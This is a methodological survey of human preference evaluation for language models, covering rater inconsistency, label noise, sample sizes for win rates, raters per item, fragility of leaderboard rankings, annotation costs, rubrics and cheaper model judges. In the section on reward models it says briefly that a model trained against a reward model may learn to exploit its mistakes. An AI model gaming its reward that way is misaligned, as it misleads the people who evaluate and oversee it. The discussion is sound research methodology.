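Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers should ask whether each vote reflects a preference before deciding how to combine votes. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people asked the same political question months apart gave almost unrelated answers. People who have no opinion often answer anyway, out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant.

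Ghafouri and colleagues apply this to labels for model answers. They argue that some labels, which they call "non-attitudes", reflect no preference. In their best example, a person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Some preferences form only when a rater is asked for them. One rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and then evasive. Sometimes the task itself fails, as when a rater gives a high score to a reply that merely repeats the prompt. The remaining labels reflect real preferences, which may be firm or half-formed.

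Researchers searched PRISM for cases in which one person had rated nearly identical material twice. In 136 of 683 such pairs (20%), the two scores were at least 15 points apart. The prompt, answer and model were exactly the same in 44 of these contradictory pairs. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as preferences formed on the spot, four as task failures and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

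The 57% figure applies only to contradictions, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are among labels in general. Four-fifths of the near-identical pairs did not meet their threshold for a contradiction. The PRISM interface could also explain some of the pairs that did. Participants rated opening answers next to those of up to three other models, so the same greeting might earn a high score beside three poor replies and a low one beside three better ones. A rater who did this would have inconsistent scores but a consistent order of preference, and most reward models need only the order.

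Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone does not explain the contradictions, which persisted among raters who passed attention checks and depended on the type of content. They also argue against relying on better statistical models to absorb the noise, because a missing preference and a preference that depends on wording need different treatment. They concede that full testing would be expensive and propose repeating a small share of items. They also accept that clear differences in quality probably produce stable preferences, and that nobody yet knows whether removing inconsistent raters leads to better models.

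Evidence that rater inconsistency matters comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. The more inconsistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points lower on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. So inconsistency does not cancel out in this dataset. But the link between inconsistency and lower scores may come partly from how people use the scale. Someone who gives nearly every request a score of 100 will rarely contradict themselves and will have a very high average. Removing inconsistent raters could therefore leave a panel that is stricter without being more accurate.

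The argument that labels don't reflect a rater's preference is convincing for some labels, especially those on greetings, close pairs and contested values. It doesn't show that this is true of most labels, and its evidence comes from scores for single answers or requests, whereas most training data consists of comparisons.

### Noise to average away, or information to keep?

Researchers who treat disagreement as noise take the majority label, or collect one vote per pair and rely on a large number of votes to average out the noise. PluriHarms shows a case where this works and one where it fails. Two of its requests ask how to find weaknesses in an app, in slightly different words. Of the people who rated both, 22% gave scores more than 30 points apart, but these differences cancelled out and the averages were 48.2 and 49.3. Two other requests ask how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety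 systems. The one that mentions "ignoring alarms" averaged 79.6, and the one that mentions maximising power output averaged 64.7. Many people's scores differed in the same direction because of the wording, so adding raters would not remove the gap.

Reward models can also remain fairly accurate when many of their training labels are randomly wrong. Wu reversed some of the labels in Anthropic's data and trained two models on the result. The smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were reversed, and by 4.5 points when 30% were. But the average gap between its scores for better and worse answers halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong. In the larger model, the gap halved at 33%.

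When Wu reversed only the 30% of pairs with the closest scores, both models lost nearly everything they had learned. Reversing all of those pairs introduces more errors than indecision would, since a rater who can't decide would get about half of them right. It resembles a bias that affects raters whenever a choice is close, such as always choosing the longer answer.

Those who want to keep the disagreement point out that a majority label makes a three-to-two vote look the same as a unanimous one. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on a model trained on combined labels to predict HelpSteer2 scores. When raters agreed on a winner, the model scored the two answers 1.57 points apart on average. When each answer had raters who strongly preferred it, the gap was still 1.34, compared with 0.86 when most raters called a tie. A language model trained on such scores learns to favour an answer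 that only one side prefers almost as strongly as one that everyone prefers. Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer. These models were better at identifying pairs that would divide raters, scoring 0.16 higher on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Neither learning the full spread of votes nor averaging them suits every kind of disagreement. A model that learns the full spread will also learn careless clicks and passing moods as if they were considered preferences. Averaging removes the careless clicks, but it also removes the preference of a minority who wanted a shorter answer.

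Researchers could estimate how much disagreement comes from lasting differences in taste, and how much from raters' own inconsistency, by having the same people judge the same pairs twice. If raters match their own earlier verdicts no more often than they match one another, there is no sign of lasting differences in taste. Suppose instead that they match themselves 90% of the time and one another 70% of the time. Raters with identical tastes would still disagree on 10% of pairs, so differences between people account for the other 20 points of the 30% disagreement, or about two-thirds of it. The three-day experiment doesn't allow this comparison because each participant judged answers to their own questions, and no two people saw the same pair.

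This kind of analysis is possible only if a dataset keeps the individual votes. HelpSteer2 removed the pairs with the most disagreement before its first release, leaving about 10,000 of the 12,000. A study of that release would have underestimated how often raters disagree, and a judge tested on it would have faced fewer hard cases.

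## How many answers and how many raters are needed?

Each extra verdict on the same pair of answers takes effort that could go into judging a new pair, so researchers have to decide how many verdicts to collect and how to spread them over items and raters. The simplest study compares two models, uses each prompt once and collects one verdict on each pair of answers.

### How precise is a win rate?

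Suppose model A wins a share p of n independent comparisons. If the researchers repeated the study with new prompts and new raters, the win rate would vary with a standard deviation, called the standard error, of √(p(1 − p)/n). About 95% of such studies would land within 1.96 standard errors of the true win rate. That distance is the margin of error, m. For a win rate near 50%, the number of comparisons needed is:

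n = 1.96² × 0.25 / m²

A margin of two percentage points therefore requires 2,401 comparisons, and halving the margin requires four times as many. With only 100 comparisons, the margin is nearly ten points, so an observed win rate of 55% is compatible with a true rate from 45% to 65%.

A margin of two points isn't enough to reliably detect a model that truly wins 52% of the time. In half of all such studies the observed win rate will fall below 52%, and the interval around it will include 50%. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the number of comparisons that will detect a real difference 90% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level:

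n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

Here δ is the distance between the true win rate and 50%, so it is 0.05 for a win rate of 55%.

| True win rate | Lead in Elo points | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 7 | About 26,300 |
| 52% | 14 | About 6,600 |
| 55% | 35 | About 1,050 |
| 60% | 70 | About 260 |
| 70% | 147 | About 66 |

These figures leave out ties. If raters call a tie on a quarter of the pairs, detecting a 55% win rate takes about 1,400 comparisons instead of 1,050.

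Many comparisons are much easier than this. Lee examined 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes each on Chatbot Arena. In the median pair, the better model won 82% of the time, a difference that 26 votes would be enough to detect. But six of the 34 pairs were within ten points of an even split, and the median pair of those needed 506 votes. Researchers testing whether a small change improved their model are more likely to face a close comparison like these six.

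Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 comparisons to estimate δ. In one example, a pilot of 50 gives a win rate of 56%, so the full study needs about 731 comparisons. But a pilot that small has a margin of error of 14 points, so the true win rate could be 70%, in which case 66 comparisons would be enough, or 50%, in which case there is no difference to detect. It is safer to decide in advance how large a difference would matter and collect enough comparisons to detect it.

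If a small study finds no significant difference, the models may still differ. But an even split in a study of 2,401 comparisons shows that the true win rate is probably between 48% and 52%.

### Studies with many models

The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of models. Ten models form 45 pairs, 20 form 190 and 100 form 4,950. For ten models, estimating each pair's win rate separately to within two percentage points would take about 108,000 comparisons in total.

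A Bradley–Terry model needs far fewer comparisons than estimating each pair separately, because comparing A with C and B with C also gives information about A and B. If the models are about equally good and each pair gets the same number of comparisons, the total needed is proportional to the number of models minus one rather than the number of pairs. Ten models then need about 21,600 comparisons for the same precision, and 20 models about 45,600. This reduction depends on the assumption that one score per model predicts every result, which is false when preferences form cycles.

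Testing many pairs also produces false positives. If ten models were equally good, testing all 45 pairs at the 5% level would find about two significant differences on average. A threshold strict enough to prevent this roughly doubles the number of comparisons needed for each pair.

Researchers who mainly want to identify the best models can collect fewer judgements of the weak ones. Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, start by judging every model on a few items, then use the ranking so far to choose which model to judge next. One of their rules picks each model with probability inversely proportional to its current rank. With ten models, the leader receives about 34% of the judgements, the runner-up 17% and the last model 3%. In simulations on translation data, such adaptive methods ranked the top models more accurately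 than dividing the judgements equally among all models. Because some models may be judged on easier items than others, Zouhar and colleagues also estimate each item's difficulty and fill in the missing scores.

Moving votes between kinds of prompt helps less. Lee proves that when the difference between two models is spread thinly over many kinds of prompt, no way of allocating votes does much better than following the natural mix of prompts.

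Some studies instead increase the number of raters until the ranking stops changing. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026) did this for synthetic speech in Indian languages, aiming for a rank correlation of at least 0.95 with the leaderboard built from all the raters. This took about 200 raters with five systems but only about 100 with seven. The difference may come from the measure itself, because swapping two neighbouring systems lowers the correlation to 0.96 with seven systems, which still meets the target, but to 0.90 with five. Even with this many raters, the confidence intervals around the scores were 17 to 21 points wide on average, so small gaps between neighbouring systems were unreliable.

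### New items or more raters per item?

Now suppose that K raters judge each of N items. The results vary for two reasons. Most raters prefer model A's answer on some prompts and model B's on others, and σ²(items) is the variance of A's share of the votes from one prompt to the next. Raters also disagree about the same prompt, and σ²(raters) is the variance of single verdicts around that prompt's share. If the verdicts are otherwise independent, the variance of the overall win rate is:

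σ²(items)/N + σ²(raters)/(NK)

Adding raters to each item reduces only the second term, while adding items reduces both. If the study can afford T verdicts in total, N equals T/K and the variance becomes:

(K × σ²(items) + σ²(raters)) / T

This rises with K, so one rater per item is best, however noisy the raters are.

When the win rate is near 50%, the two variances add up to 0.25, and σ²(raters) equals (1 − a)/2, where a is the raw agreement between two raters. If they agree 72% of the time, σ²(raters) is 0.14 and σ²(items) is 0.11. The table uses these values to show the precision of an estimate from 1,200 verdicts.

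| Raters per item | Items | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 2.8 points |
| 3 | 400 | 3.9 points |
| 5 | 240 | 4.7 points |
| 10 | 120 | 6.3 points |

There is an exception when the researchers care only about the prompts in their test set. The items then aren't a sample from a larger set, so σ²(items) drops out and only the total number of verdicts matters.

*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) found similar results for a different task, predicting how a panel of raters would label the emotion in a piece of dialogue. A second extra label on the same item improved predictions less than half as much as the first extra label. With a fixed budget, spreading labels over many items worked better than concentrating them on a few in all 15 conditions tested, and the difference was significant in 14.

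More raters per item can pay off when new items are expensive, for example because a lawyer has to write each case. If a new item costs c times as much as one verdict, the best number of raters per item is approximately:

K = √( c × σ²(raters) / σ²(items) )

With 72% agreement, K is about 1.1 when an item costs the same as a verdict, and 3 when it costs seven times as much. Lower agreement raises K, so at 60% the two values are 2 and 5.3.

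A study can't measure agreement between raters if only one rater judges each item, so several raters should still judge a small share of the items, as in Stiennon and colleagues' shared pool.

### How much better is a majority of three?

Collecting three verdicts per item does make each label more reliable, and a simple model shows by how much. Suppose every item has one answer that raters tend to prefer, and each rater independently chooses it with probability p. The earlier formula for agreement between two raters then gives:

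p² + (1 − p)² = 0.72

Solving this gives p = 0.83, so raters who agree 72% of the time each give the shared answer about 83% of the time. A majority of three gives it when all three raters do or exactly two do:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.92

The majority matches another rater when both give the shared answer or both miss it, which happens about 78% of the time (0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17). The increase from 72% to 78% is small compared with the improvement in the labels because the other rater is still wrong 17% of the time. A majority of five would match another rater 81% of the time, and no panel of any size could exceed 83%.

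Stiennon and colleagues found that using the majority verdict of three raters instead of one rater's verdict raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77% on comparisons with enough shared labels.

The result also suggests why those raters disagreed. If they had been unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, a majority of three would have matched the researchers no more often than a single rater. The observed 77% is much closer to the 78% expected if every rater occasionally misses a shared answer. A majority vote still won't correct a mistake that most raters share.

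More accurate labels do not necessarily improve a study. Suppose one language model writes the better summary for 55% of posts, and researchers want a 90% chance of detecting this. Under the simple model, they need about 2,400 single verdicts, or about 1,460 majority labels, which take nearly 4,400 verdicts to produce.

### Why do some studies recommend more than ten raters?

Published advice on this question seems contradictory. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) recommends a single rater per item. Professional translators marked the errors in machine translations of 181 documents, with three translators checking each output. The researchers then sampled these ratings to simulate repeated studies. They counted a pair of studies as stable if every significant difference between systems in the first pointed the same way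 in the second. Studies with one rating per document were consistently more stable than those with two ratings on half as many documents.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, concluded the opposite, that adding raters is often more effective than adding items. They simulated a panel of raters and two models, one whose responses followed the same distribution as the panel's and one whose responses were a distorted version. They then looked for the smallest number of ratings that would let a statistical test tell the two models apart. For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough with at least one measure, almost always with more than ten raters per item. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, ran similar simulations with numerical scores and found that even 100 raters per item could be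 worthwhile.

Much of the conflict disappears once the results are separated by what each study was trying to measure.

| Study | Ratings | Aim | Best number of raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riley and colleagues | Errors in translations | Put systems in a stable order | 1 (compared only with 2) |
| Pandita and colleagues | Toxicity, chatbot safety, offensiveness, job tweets | Match the most common label | 1 or 2 in four of five sets of labels |
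| Pandita and colleagues | Same | Match the full spread of labels | 40 to 240 |
| Homan and colleagues | Offensiveness and toxicity | Match the average score of each item | Up to 100 |
| Homan and colleagues | Same | Count the items on which one model is closer to the raters | Few, with more items |

Measuring the spread of opinion on each item requires many raters, because one verdict shows almost nothing about that spread. If 70% of people prefer Answer B, an estimate based on a single rater will be either 0% or 100%. With ten raters the estimate has a standard error of 14 points, and with 100 the error is still nearly five points. These errors carry over into any measure that compares a model's output with the estimated share.

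Counting wins is less sensitive to such errors. Homan and colleagues explain that a small change in two models' scores on an item usually leaves the same model ahead, so extra raters add little and extra items add more. Pandita and colleagues used a similar count, but found that the best number of raters ranged from 1 to 80. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), by two members of the team, recommends adding items to find out whether a model matches the majority, and adding raters to capture the range of opinion. An older translation study, cited by Riley and colleagues, is consistent with this advice. The 2015 study called for at least 15 ratings per item, but it aimed to score each translation accurately, not to rank systems.

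The simulations probably also exaggerate the value of extra raters. On the toxicity data, the best design for matching the full spread used 1,000 ratings with 120 raters per item, which leaves only about eight items. Eight were enough because the simulation distorted model B's responses on every item. A real model is better than its rival on some prompts and worse on others, and eight prompts are far too few to average out those differences. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one way of distorting the responses and did not check their results on newly collected data.

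Most of the data in both sets of simulations are also safety and toxicity labels, where people may disagree for lasting reasons and researchers may want to measure the disagreement itself. Neither study used comparisons of two model answers. The variance formula and the translation results both support using one rater per item to estimate a win rate between two models. Ten or more raters per item is a better starting point for testing whether a model judge can predict how divided people will be.

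### How many different people?

A study that collects one verdict per item still needs several raters, because each rater's tastes affect many of their verdicts in the same direction. If model A writes longer answers than model B, a rater who likes detail will repeatedly favour A, and adding items will not cancel this out.

Suppose raters' individual win rates for model A vary with a standard deviation of ten points. With five raters, this variation alone gives a margin of error of nearly nine points, even if they judge thousands of items. With 100 raters, the margin from this variation falls to two points. To get a margin of two or three points, a study may therefore need well over 100 people, each judging a modest number of pairs, unless raters' tastes vary less than in this example.

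Lee found almost no sign of dependence between votes on Chatbot Arena, but checked by looking for votes on the same prompt. People rarely submit identical prompts, so this check is little help in judging whether repeated votes by the same person are dependent.

*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to *Forest vs Tree*, measured the effect of having the same people rate many items. It used toxicity data in which the same people had judged batches of 20 comments. In simulations that kept these batches together, the number of ratings needed to tell two models apart by accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. The best number of raters per item stayed at one for accuracy, but rose from 9 to 20 for a measure based on the spread of labels. Studies that ignore who gave each rating will therefore tend to overstate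 the certainty of their results.

The stability of a ranking also depends on how researchers assign work to raters. Riley and colleagues found that rankings of English–German systems were about twice as stable when one translator judged every system's version of a document as when they assigned outputs without restriction. Under this arrangement, a strict translator lowers every system's score equally. Pairwise comparisons have the same advantage because the same rater always sees both answers. Riley and colleagues also advise giving all raters equal shares of the work, although only one of their two datasets supported this.

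### Can a few votes change the ranking?

Even a very large number of votes may not settle which model ranks first. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), Huang, Shen and colleagues estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking. In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes from the GPT-4 period, removing two votes (0.003%) changed the top model from one version of GPT-4 to another.

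In both votes, the second-place version of GPT-4 had lost to a far weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. A Bradley–Terry model gives a win over such an opponent a probability close to 1, so a loss lowers the score much more than a win raises it. Removing the two losses was enough to put that version first because the two versions of GPT-4 already had nearly equal scores.

The result describes the worst case. When Huang and colleagues removed 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes at random, the same model stayed on top in 77 of 100 trials. In every other dataset they tested, it stayed on top in all 100. Rankings that don't use human votes can also be fragile. Those based on model judges were not consistently more or less fragile than those based on human votes, and removing 17 of about 110,000 basketball results changed the top team in a ranking of NBA teams.

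Chatbot Arena also publishes ranks that let models share a place when their confidence intervals overlap. These ranks were more robust, but removing 29 votes still changed which models shared first place. It is therefore safer to treat models with nearly equal scores on such a leaderboard as tied, even when the number of votes is very large.

Rankings from MT-Bench were much harder to overturn. Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of 3,355 human votes (2.74%) before Claude-v1 replaced GPT-4 at the top. They suggest that MT-Bench rankings are more robust because experts judged the answers and the 80 questions were designed to separate models. But MT-Bench also included only six models, and a ranking is harder to overturn when the top two are further apart.

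Lee also credits the choice of questions, because results varied about 1.5 times as much between prompts on Chatbot Arena as on MT-Bench. Part of that difference probably comes from the calculation. Most Arena prompts have a single vote, so one rater's idiosyncratic choice is counted as a difference between prompts, while MT-Bench has several votes per question to average. Some pairs were hard to separate even with carefully chosen questions. Three of the 15 MT-Bench pairs Lee examined were within ten points of an even split, and the median of those three would have needed 1,878 votes.

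## What does human ranking cost, and what cheaper substitutes are there?

A study's cost is the number of judgements multiplied by the price of each. In studies from 2025 and 2026, that price ranged from about ten cents for a trained annotator's quick comparison to about $10 for a lawyer's. Most of the difference comes from how long the answers take to read and the reader's hourly rate.

### From hourly pay to the cost of a usable judgement

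Suppose each judgement takes t hours and raters earn w dollars an hour. The platform that recruits them adds a fee, f, as a share of their pay. The researchers keep a share u of the judgements they pay for, and they also spend F dollars on instructions, training and quality checks. If they end up with N usable judgements, each one costs:

t × w × (1 + f) / u + F/N

The share u falls when researchers throw out careless raters' work or mix in practice pairs or repeats, which take as long to judge as other pairs but don't count towards the result.

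Five models form ten pairs. Comparing each pair on 500 prompts, with three raters per item, takes 15,000 judgements.

| | Short answers, crowdworkers | Long reports, experts |
|---|---|---|
| Time per judgement | 3 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Hourly pay | $20 | $100 |
| Total hours | 750 | 7,500 |
| Raters' pay | $15,000 | $750,000 |
| With a 30% fee and one judgement in five discarded | About $24,400 | About $1.2 million |

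The design of the study affects these totals as much as the pay does. Using one rater per item instead of three cuts both bills by two-thirds. If raters agree 72% of the time, this raises the margin of error on each pair's win rate only from about 3.5 points to 4.4. If all ten pairs use the same 500 prompts, raters could also save reading time by ranking the five answers to each prompt together.

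### Documented times and prices

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which trained reward models, reports that its annotators took between ten seconds and five minutes per pair, at a cost of $0.10 to $0.70. Longer answers take more time to compare. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), raters took an average of 419 seconds (about seven minutes) to pick the better of two long answers to deliberately difficult questions.

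When those raters also marked the passages they liked and disliked, the time rose by only 9%, to 455 seconds, because most of the work is reading the answers and deciding between them. A model then rewrote each disliked passage, and the old and new versions formed another training pair, so one session produced about ten pairs instead of one. The extra pairs may help to train a model, but they don't make a win rate more precise, because no rater compared the two versions.

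Collecting written explanations costs more. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) allowed an hour for six pairs of programs when raters had to give their reasons. At about €15 an hour, that is about €2.50 a pair. A screening test in the same project allowed 15 minutes for eight pairs, or less than two minutes each. Raters' stated reasons are weak evidence of what caused their choices, so the extra eight minutes per pair may not be worth paying for.

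The best figures for experts come from law. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 practising lawyers judged legal documents written by a model, making 1,530 comparisons and scoring documents against a list of criteria 1,539 times. The work took 242 hours, which the researchers value at about $48,500. Nobody paid that sum, because many of the lawyers worked for free. The researchers valued lawyers from partner firms at $1,000 an hour and lawyers who came through the data company Snorkel AI at $125 an hour. At these rates, about 21 hours from the partner firms account for more than 40% of the total.

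The comparisons took less than half as long as the scoring, so they averaged at most a little over three minutes each. At the overall average of $200 an hour, that is about $10 per comparison. Some specialists cost more. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) cites a rate of up to $500 an hour for oncologists.

### Discarded work and delay

Discarding some workers' labels can more than double the cost of those that remain. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026), crowdworkers read Reddit comments and decided whether "they" meant a group, an unspecified person or one particular person. Their labels cost $40.98 per 100, but excluding 23 of the 41 crowdworkers raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable labels. Local students' labels cost $68.75 per 100, between the two crowdworker figures.

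This is probably close to a worst case, because Hartmann removed everyone who did badly on a set of harder items and then kept only the better half of the rest. Researchers who collect preferences don't have an answer key, as Hartmann did, so they usually drop raters who disagree with them, which may remove people with different tastes as well as careless ones.

| Source | Judgement | Time | Cost |
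|---|---|---|---|
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | Pair of answers | 10 seconds to 5 minutes | $0.10 to $0.70 |
| Hartmann | Meaning of "they" in a comment | About 1 minute | $0.41, or $0.93 if usable |
| Yang and colleagues | Pair of legal documents | About 3 minutes | About $10 (estimated value) |
| *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* | Pair of long answers | 7 minutes | Not given |
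| *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* | Pair of programs, with written reasons | 10 minutes | €2.50 |

Human judgements also take time to collect. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), crowdworkers finished each labelling study within two days, while students working for course credit took several weeks. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 judgements a week for about nine months. At that pace, the 15,000 judgements in the five-model example would take five to eight weeks, which is too slow for a team that wants to test a new version of its model every few days.

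### Advertised pay and the buyer's price

Advertised pay for this kind of work varies even more. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* collects the hourly rates that platforms post on their job boards. On 4 December 2026, the median rate for work in law, medicine and finance open to US residents was $24 on the lowest-paying platform and $300 on the highest. Each category covers many different jobs, so these rates are only a starting point for a budget.

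The advertised rates are also what platforms offer workers, not what they charge researchers. According to ICCR, a coalition of investors, platforms take a fee out of the client's price before paying workers, so researchers pay more than the advertised rate. Workers often earn less than that rate because some of their time is unpaid. ICCR cites an International Labour Organization estimate that workers on such platforms spend 20 minutes on unpaid activities, such as looking for tasks, for every paid hour. At that ratio, a rater on $20 an hour earns $15 for each hour spent.

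### Time limits and unpaid training

Some ways of lowering the price also make the judgements worse. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a September 2025 report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States, whose median pay was $15 an hour. About 69% had tasks with an expected completion time, and more than half of those workers felt the time was often too short to do the task accurately. One former worker on the platform Outlier described having five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. Others said they weren't paid for work beyond the limit.

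A five-minute limit on a ten-minute task halves the nominal cost, but the rater then either works the other five minutes unpaid or skims. A rater who skims can judge by little except length, layout and tone. The project on Reddit summaries reduced this pressure by paying raters by the hour, however many comparisons they made, although it also required a minimum speed.

About a quarter of the workers in the survey received no pay for training, and 53% received none for the tests they took to qualify for work. Only 13% said they never got tasks for which they lacked adequate training. AWU-CWA and TechEquity also report that in late 2024 Google stopped encouraging raters to skip answers outside their expertise and instead encouraged them to rate the parts they understood. This makes it easier to find a rater for a specialist answer, but more likely that nobody will notice a mistake like the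 wrong statute in the lease example.

The survey's percentages may not apply to data workers in general, because the organisers found respondents through social media and workers' networks, and people with complaints may have been more likely to reply. Researchers can still take sensible precautions, such as paying workers for training and running a pilot with no time limit to measure how long the task takes.

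### Word counts, reward models and user votes

The cheapest substitute for human judgement is a word-overlap score such as ROUGE, which costs almost nothing once someone has written a reference text for each prompt. But ROUGE agrees less with raters as models improve. In the project on Reddit summaries, it picked the summary that raters preferred about 57% of the time when both summaries came from a model trained only to imitate human-written ones. When both came from a model trained on human comparisons, the figure fell to about 50%, no better than guessing.

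A reward model is also cheap to run, but training one requires human comparisons, and the Reddit project needed thousands of hours of raters' time. A reward model can also exaggerate raters' tastes. When raters had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the shorter version 76.4% of the time, but the project's larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. A reward model is especially unreliable for evaluating a language model trained against it, because the language model may have learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

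Votes from users cost researchers little beyond running the site, because users write their own prompts and read the answers anyway. But the researchers can't control who votes, on which prompts, or how carefully. Clicks are even harder to interpret. A person who closes the chat after one reply may have found what they needed or given up, and most users see only one answer, so their behaviour doesn't show which of two answers they would have preferred.

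### Rubrics

A rubric breaks quality into separate criteria, each worth a number of points. Experts have to write it, but a less qualified person or a model can then apply it to any number of answers. In the lease example, a criterion requiring the statute to come from the right state would have caught the mistake in Answer B that all five raters missed.

Rubrics work less well when the important qualities are hard to list in advance. Yang and colleagues tested this on 30 legal tasks. They prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers at three levels of quality, then checked whether lawyers' judgements matched the intended order. The rank correlation with that order averaged 0.908 when lawyers compared answers and 0.150 when they scored them with rubrics. On a measure based on single judgements, where 0.5 is chance, comparisons scored 0.669 and rubrics 0.542. Comparisons also did better when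 models judged the answers.

The result applies only to these rubrics, and the intended order was only what the prompts were meant to produce, though a lawyer with over 30 years' experience had judged the differences realistic. But it shows that a rubric written by experts can miss most of a difference that the same lawyers notice when comparing two answers side by side. Rubrics also took the lawyers more than twice as long as comparisons, so they save money only if someone cheaper applies them. Their main advantage is that, unlike comparisons, they record which requirements an answer failed.

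### AlpacaFarm's simulated raters

Model judges became attractive mainly because they were cheap. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) made an influential early case for them in *AlpacaFarm*, which was meant to let researchers test training methods without paying for human comparisons each time.

The researchers first collected human comparisons to use as a benchmark. They tested 34 crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept the 16 who agreed with the researchers' own choices more than 70% of the time. The crowdworkers earned $0.25 per pair, or a median of $21 an hour, which implies about 43 seconds per pair. Their pay came to $250 per 1,000 comparisons, but the total cost was $300; a 20% platform fee would explain the difference. At this price, the training set of 10,000 pairs cost $3,000, and each model tested on 805 prompts cost another $242.

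They then built 13 simulated raters by giving different prompts to three OpenAI models. This pool cost $12 per 1,000 comparisons, one twenty-fifth of the human price. It matched the majority choice of three human raters 65% of the time, while another human matched it 66% of the time. GPT-4 with a single prompt matched it 68% of the time. The human benchmark was low, since 66% implies that two of these crowdworkers agreed on only about 62% of the pairs, if all the pairs were equally difficult.

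GPT-4's verdicts also varied much less than people's. Dubois and colleagues measured how often one verdict differed from the majority of three others from the same source. The rate was 0.35 for people, 0.26 for the pool and 0.1 for a single GPT-4 judge.

The low variation in the single GPT-4 judge's labels made the simulation misleading. When a language model trains against a reward model built from human labels, people judge its answers to be better at first and then worse. This decline never appeared with the single judge's labels, so a researcher who relied on them would have trained for too long. Dubois and colleagues reproduced the decline by using the whole pool and reversing a quarter of its labels at random.

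With this noisy pool supplying the training labels, the simulation ranked 11 systems in nearly the same order as the human version did (a correlation of 0.98). It was much less useful for producing a good model:

| Labels used for training | Win rate in human comparisons |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 44% |
| Noisy simulated pool | 43% |
| Single GPT-4 judge | 50% |
| Human raters | 55% |

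The cheap labels were therefore good enough to show which training method worked best, but human labels still produced a better model. All the trained models were small, and the prompts were fairly simple.

The simulated raters also shared the crowdworkers' preference for longer answers. People preferred the longer answer 62% of the time, and the simulated pool did so 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, gives the rule of thumb that human data is "high-noise and low-bias". The *AlpacaFarm* results support the claim about noise but can't test the claim about bias, because Dubois and colleagues defined bias as departure from the human majority, so people had no bias by definition.

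### What a model judge costs

In the same year, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, estimated that a preference label cost $0.06 from a model and $0.67 from a human. For the model, they used GPT-4's prices at the time and assumed 830 input tokens (words or parts of words) and 61 output tokens. They doubled the result because the model has to judge each pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first or second answer. For the human, they used Google Cloud's labelling price of about $0.11 per 50 words and a typical item of 304 words.

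These are list prices, and they leave out the cost of training raters and setting up the judge. The experiment itself used Google's PaLM 2 as the judge and human labels from existing datasets. Replacing human labels with PaLM 2's made little difference to the summaries. People preferred summaries from a model trained on PaLM 2's labels to those from the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a model trained on human labels. The effect on the reward model was larger. It predicted 74.2% of new human choices correctly when trained on PaLM 2's labels, compared with 79.3% when trained on human labels.

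By 2026, the price of a label depended mainly on which model produced it. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), GPT-5.2 classified about 26,000 TikTok comments for $28, or $0.001 each, while crowdworkers cost $0.083 per comment. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* estimates a cost per example of at most $0.0025 for a model run on the researchers' own hardware and $0.36 for GPT-5.2 Pro. Crowdworkers cost £0.41 (about $0.55) per example for three labels, including fees, so one label from GPT-5.2 Pro cost about twice as much as one from a crowdworker.

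Both studies involved labelling short texts, but their prices give a rough idea of what ranking would cost. GPT-5.2 Pro cost $21 per million input tokens and $168 per million output tokens. At those rates, the two calls in Lee and colleagues' estimate would cost $0.055, almost the same as with GPT-4 in 2023. If the model also wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each verdict, the total would rise to about $0.73, more than their figure for a human.

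A model judge could compare all 5,000 pairs of answers in the five-model example for about $280 without reasoning or $3,600 with it, while crowdworkers would cost $15,000. Model judges save the most when human judgement is most expensive. If each pair took a person half an hour to read, experts would cost $750,000, while the longer text would add only about $2,000 to the model's cost.

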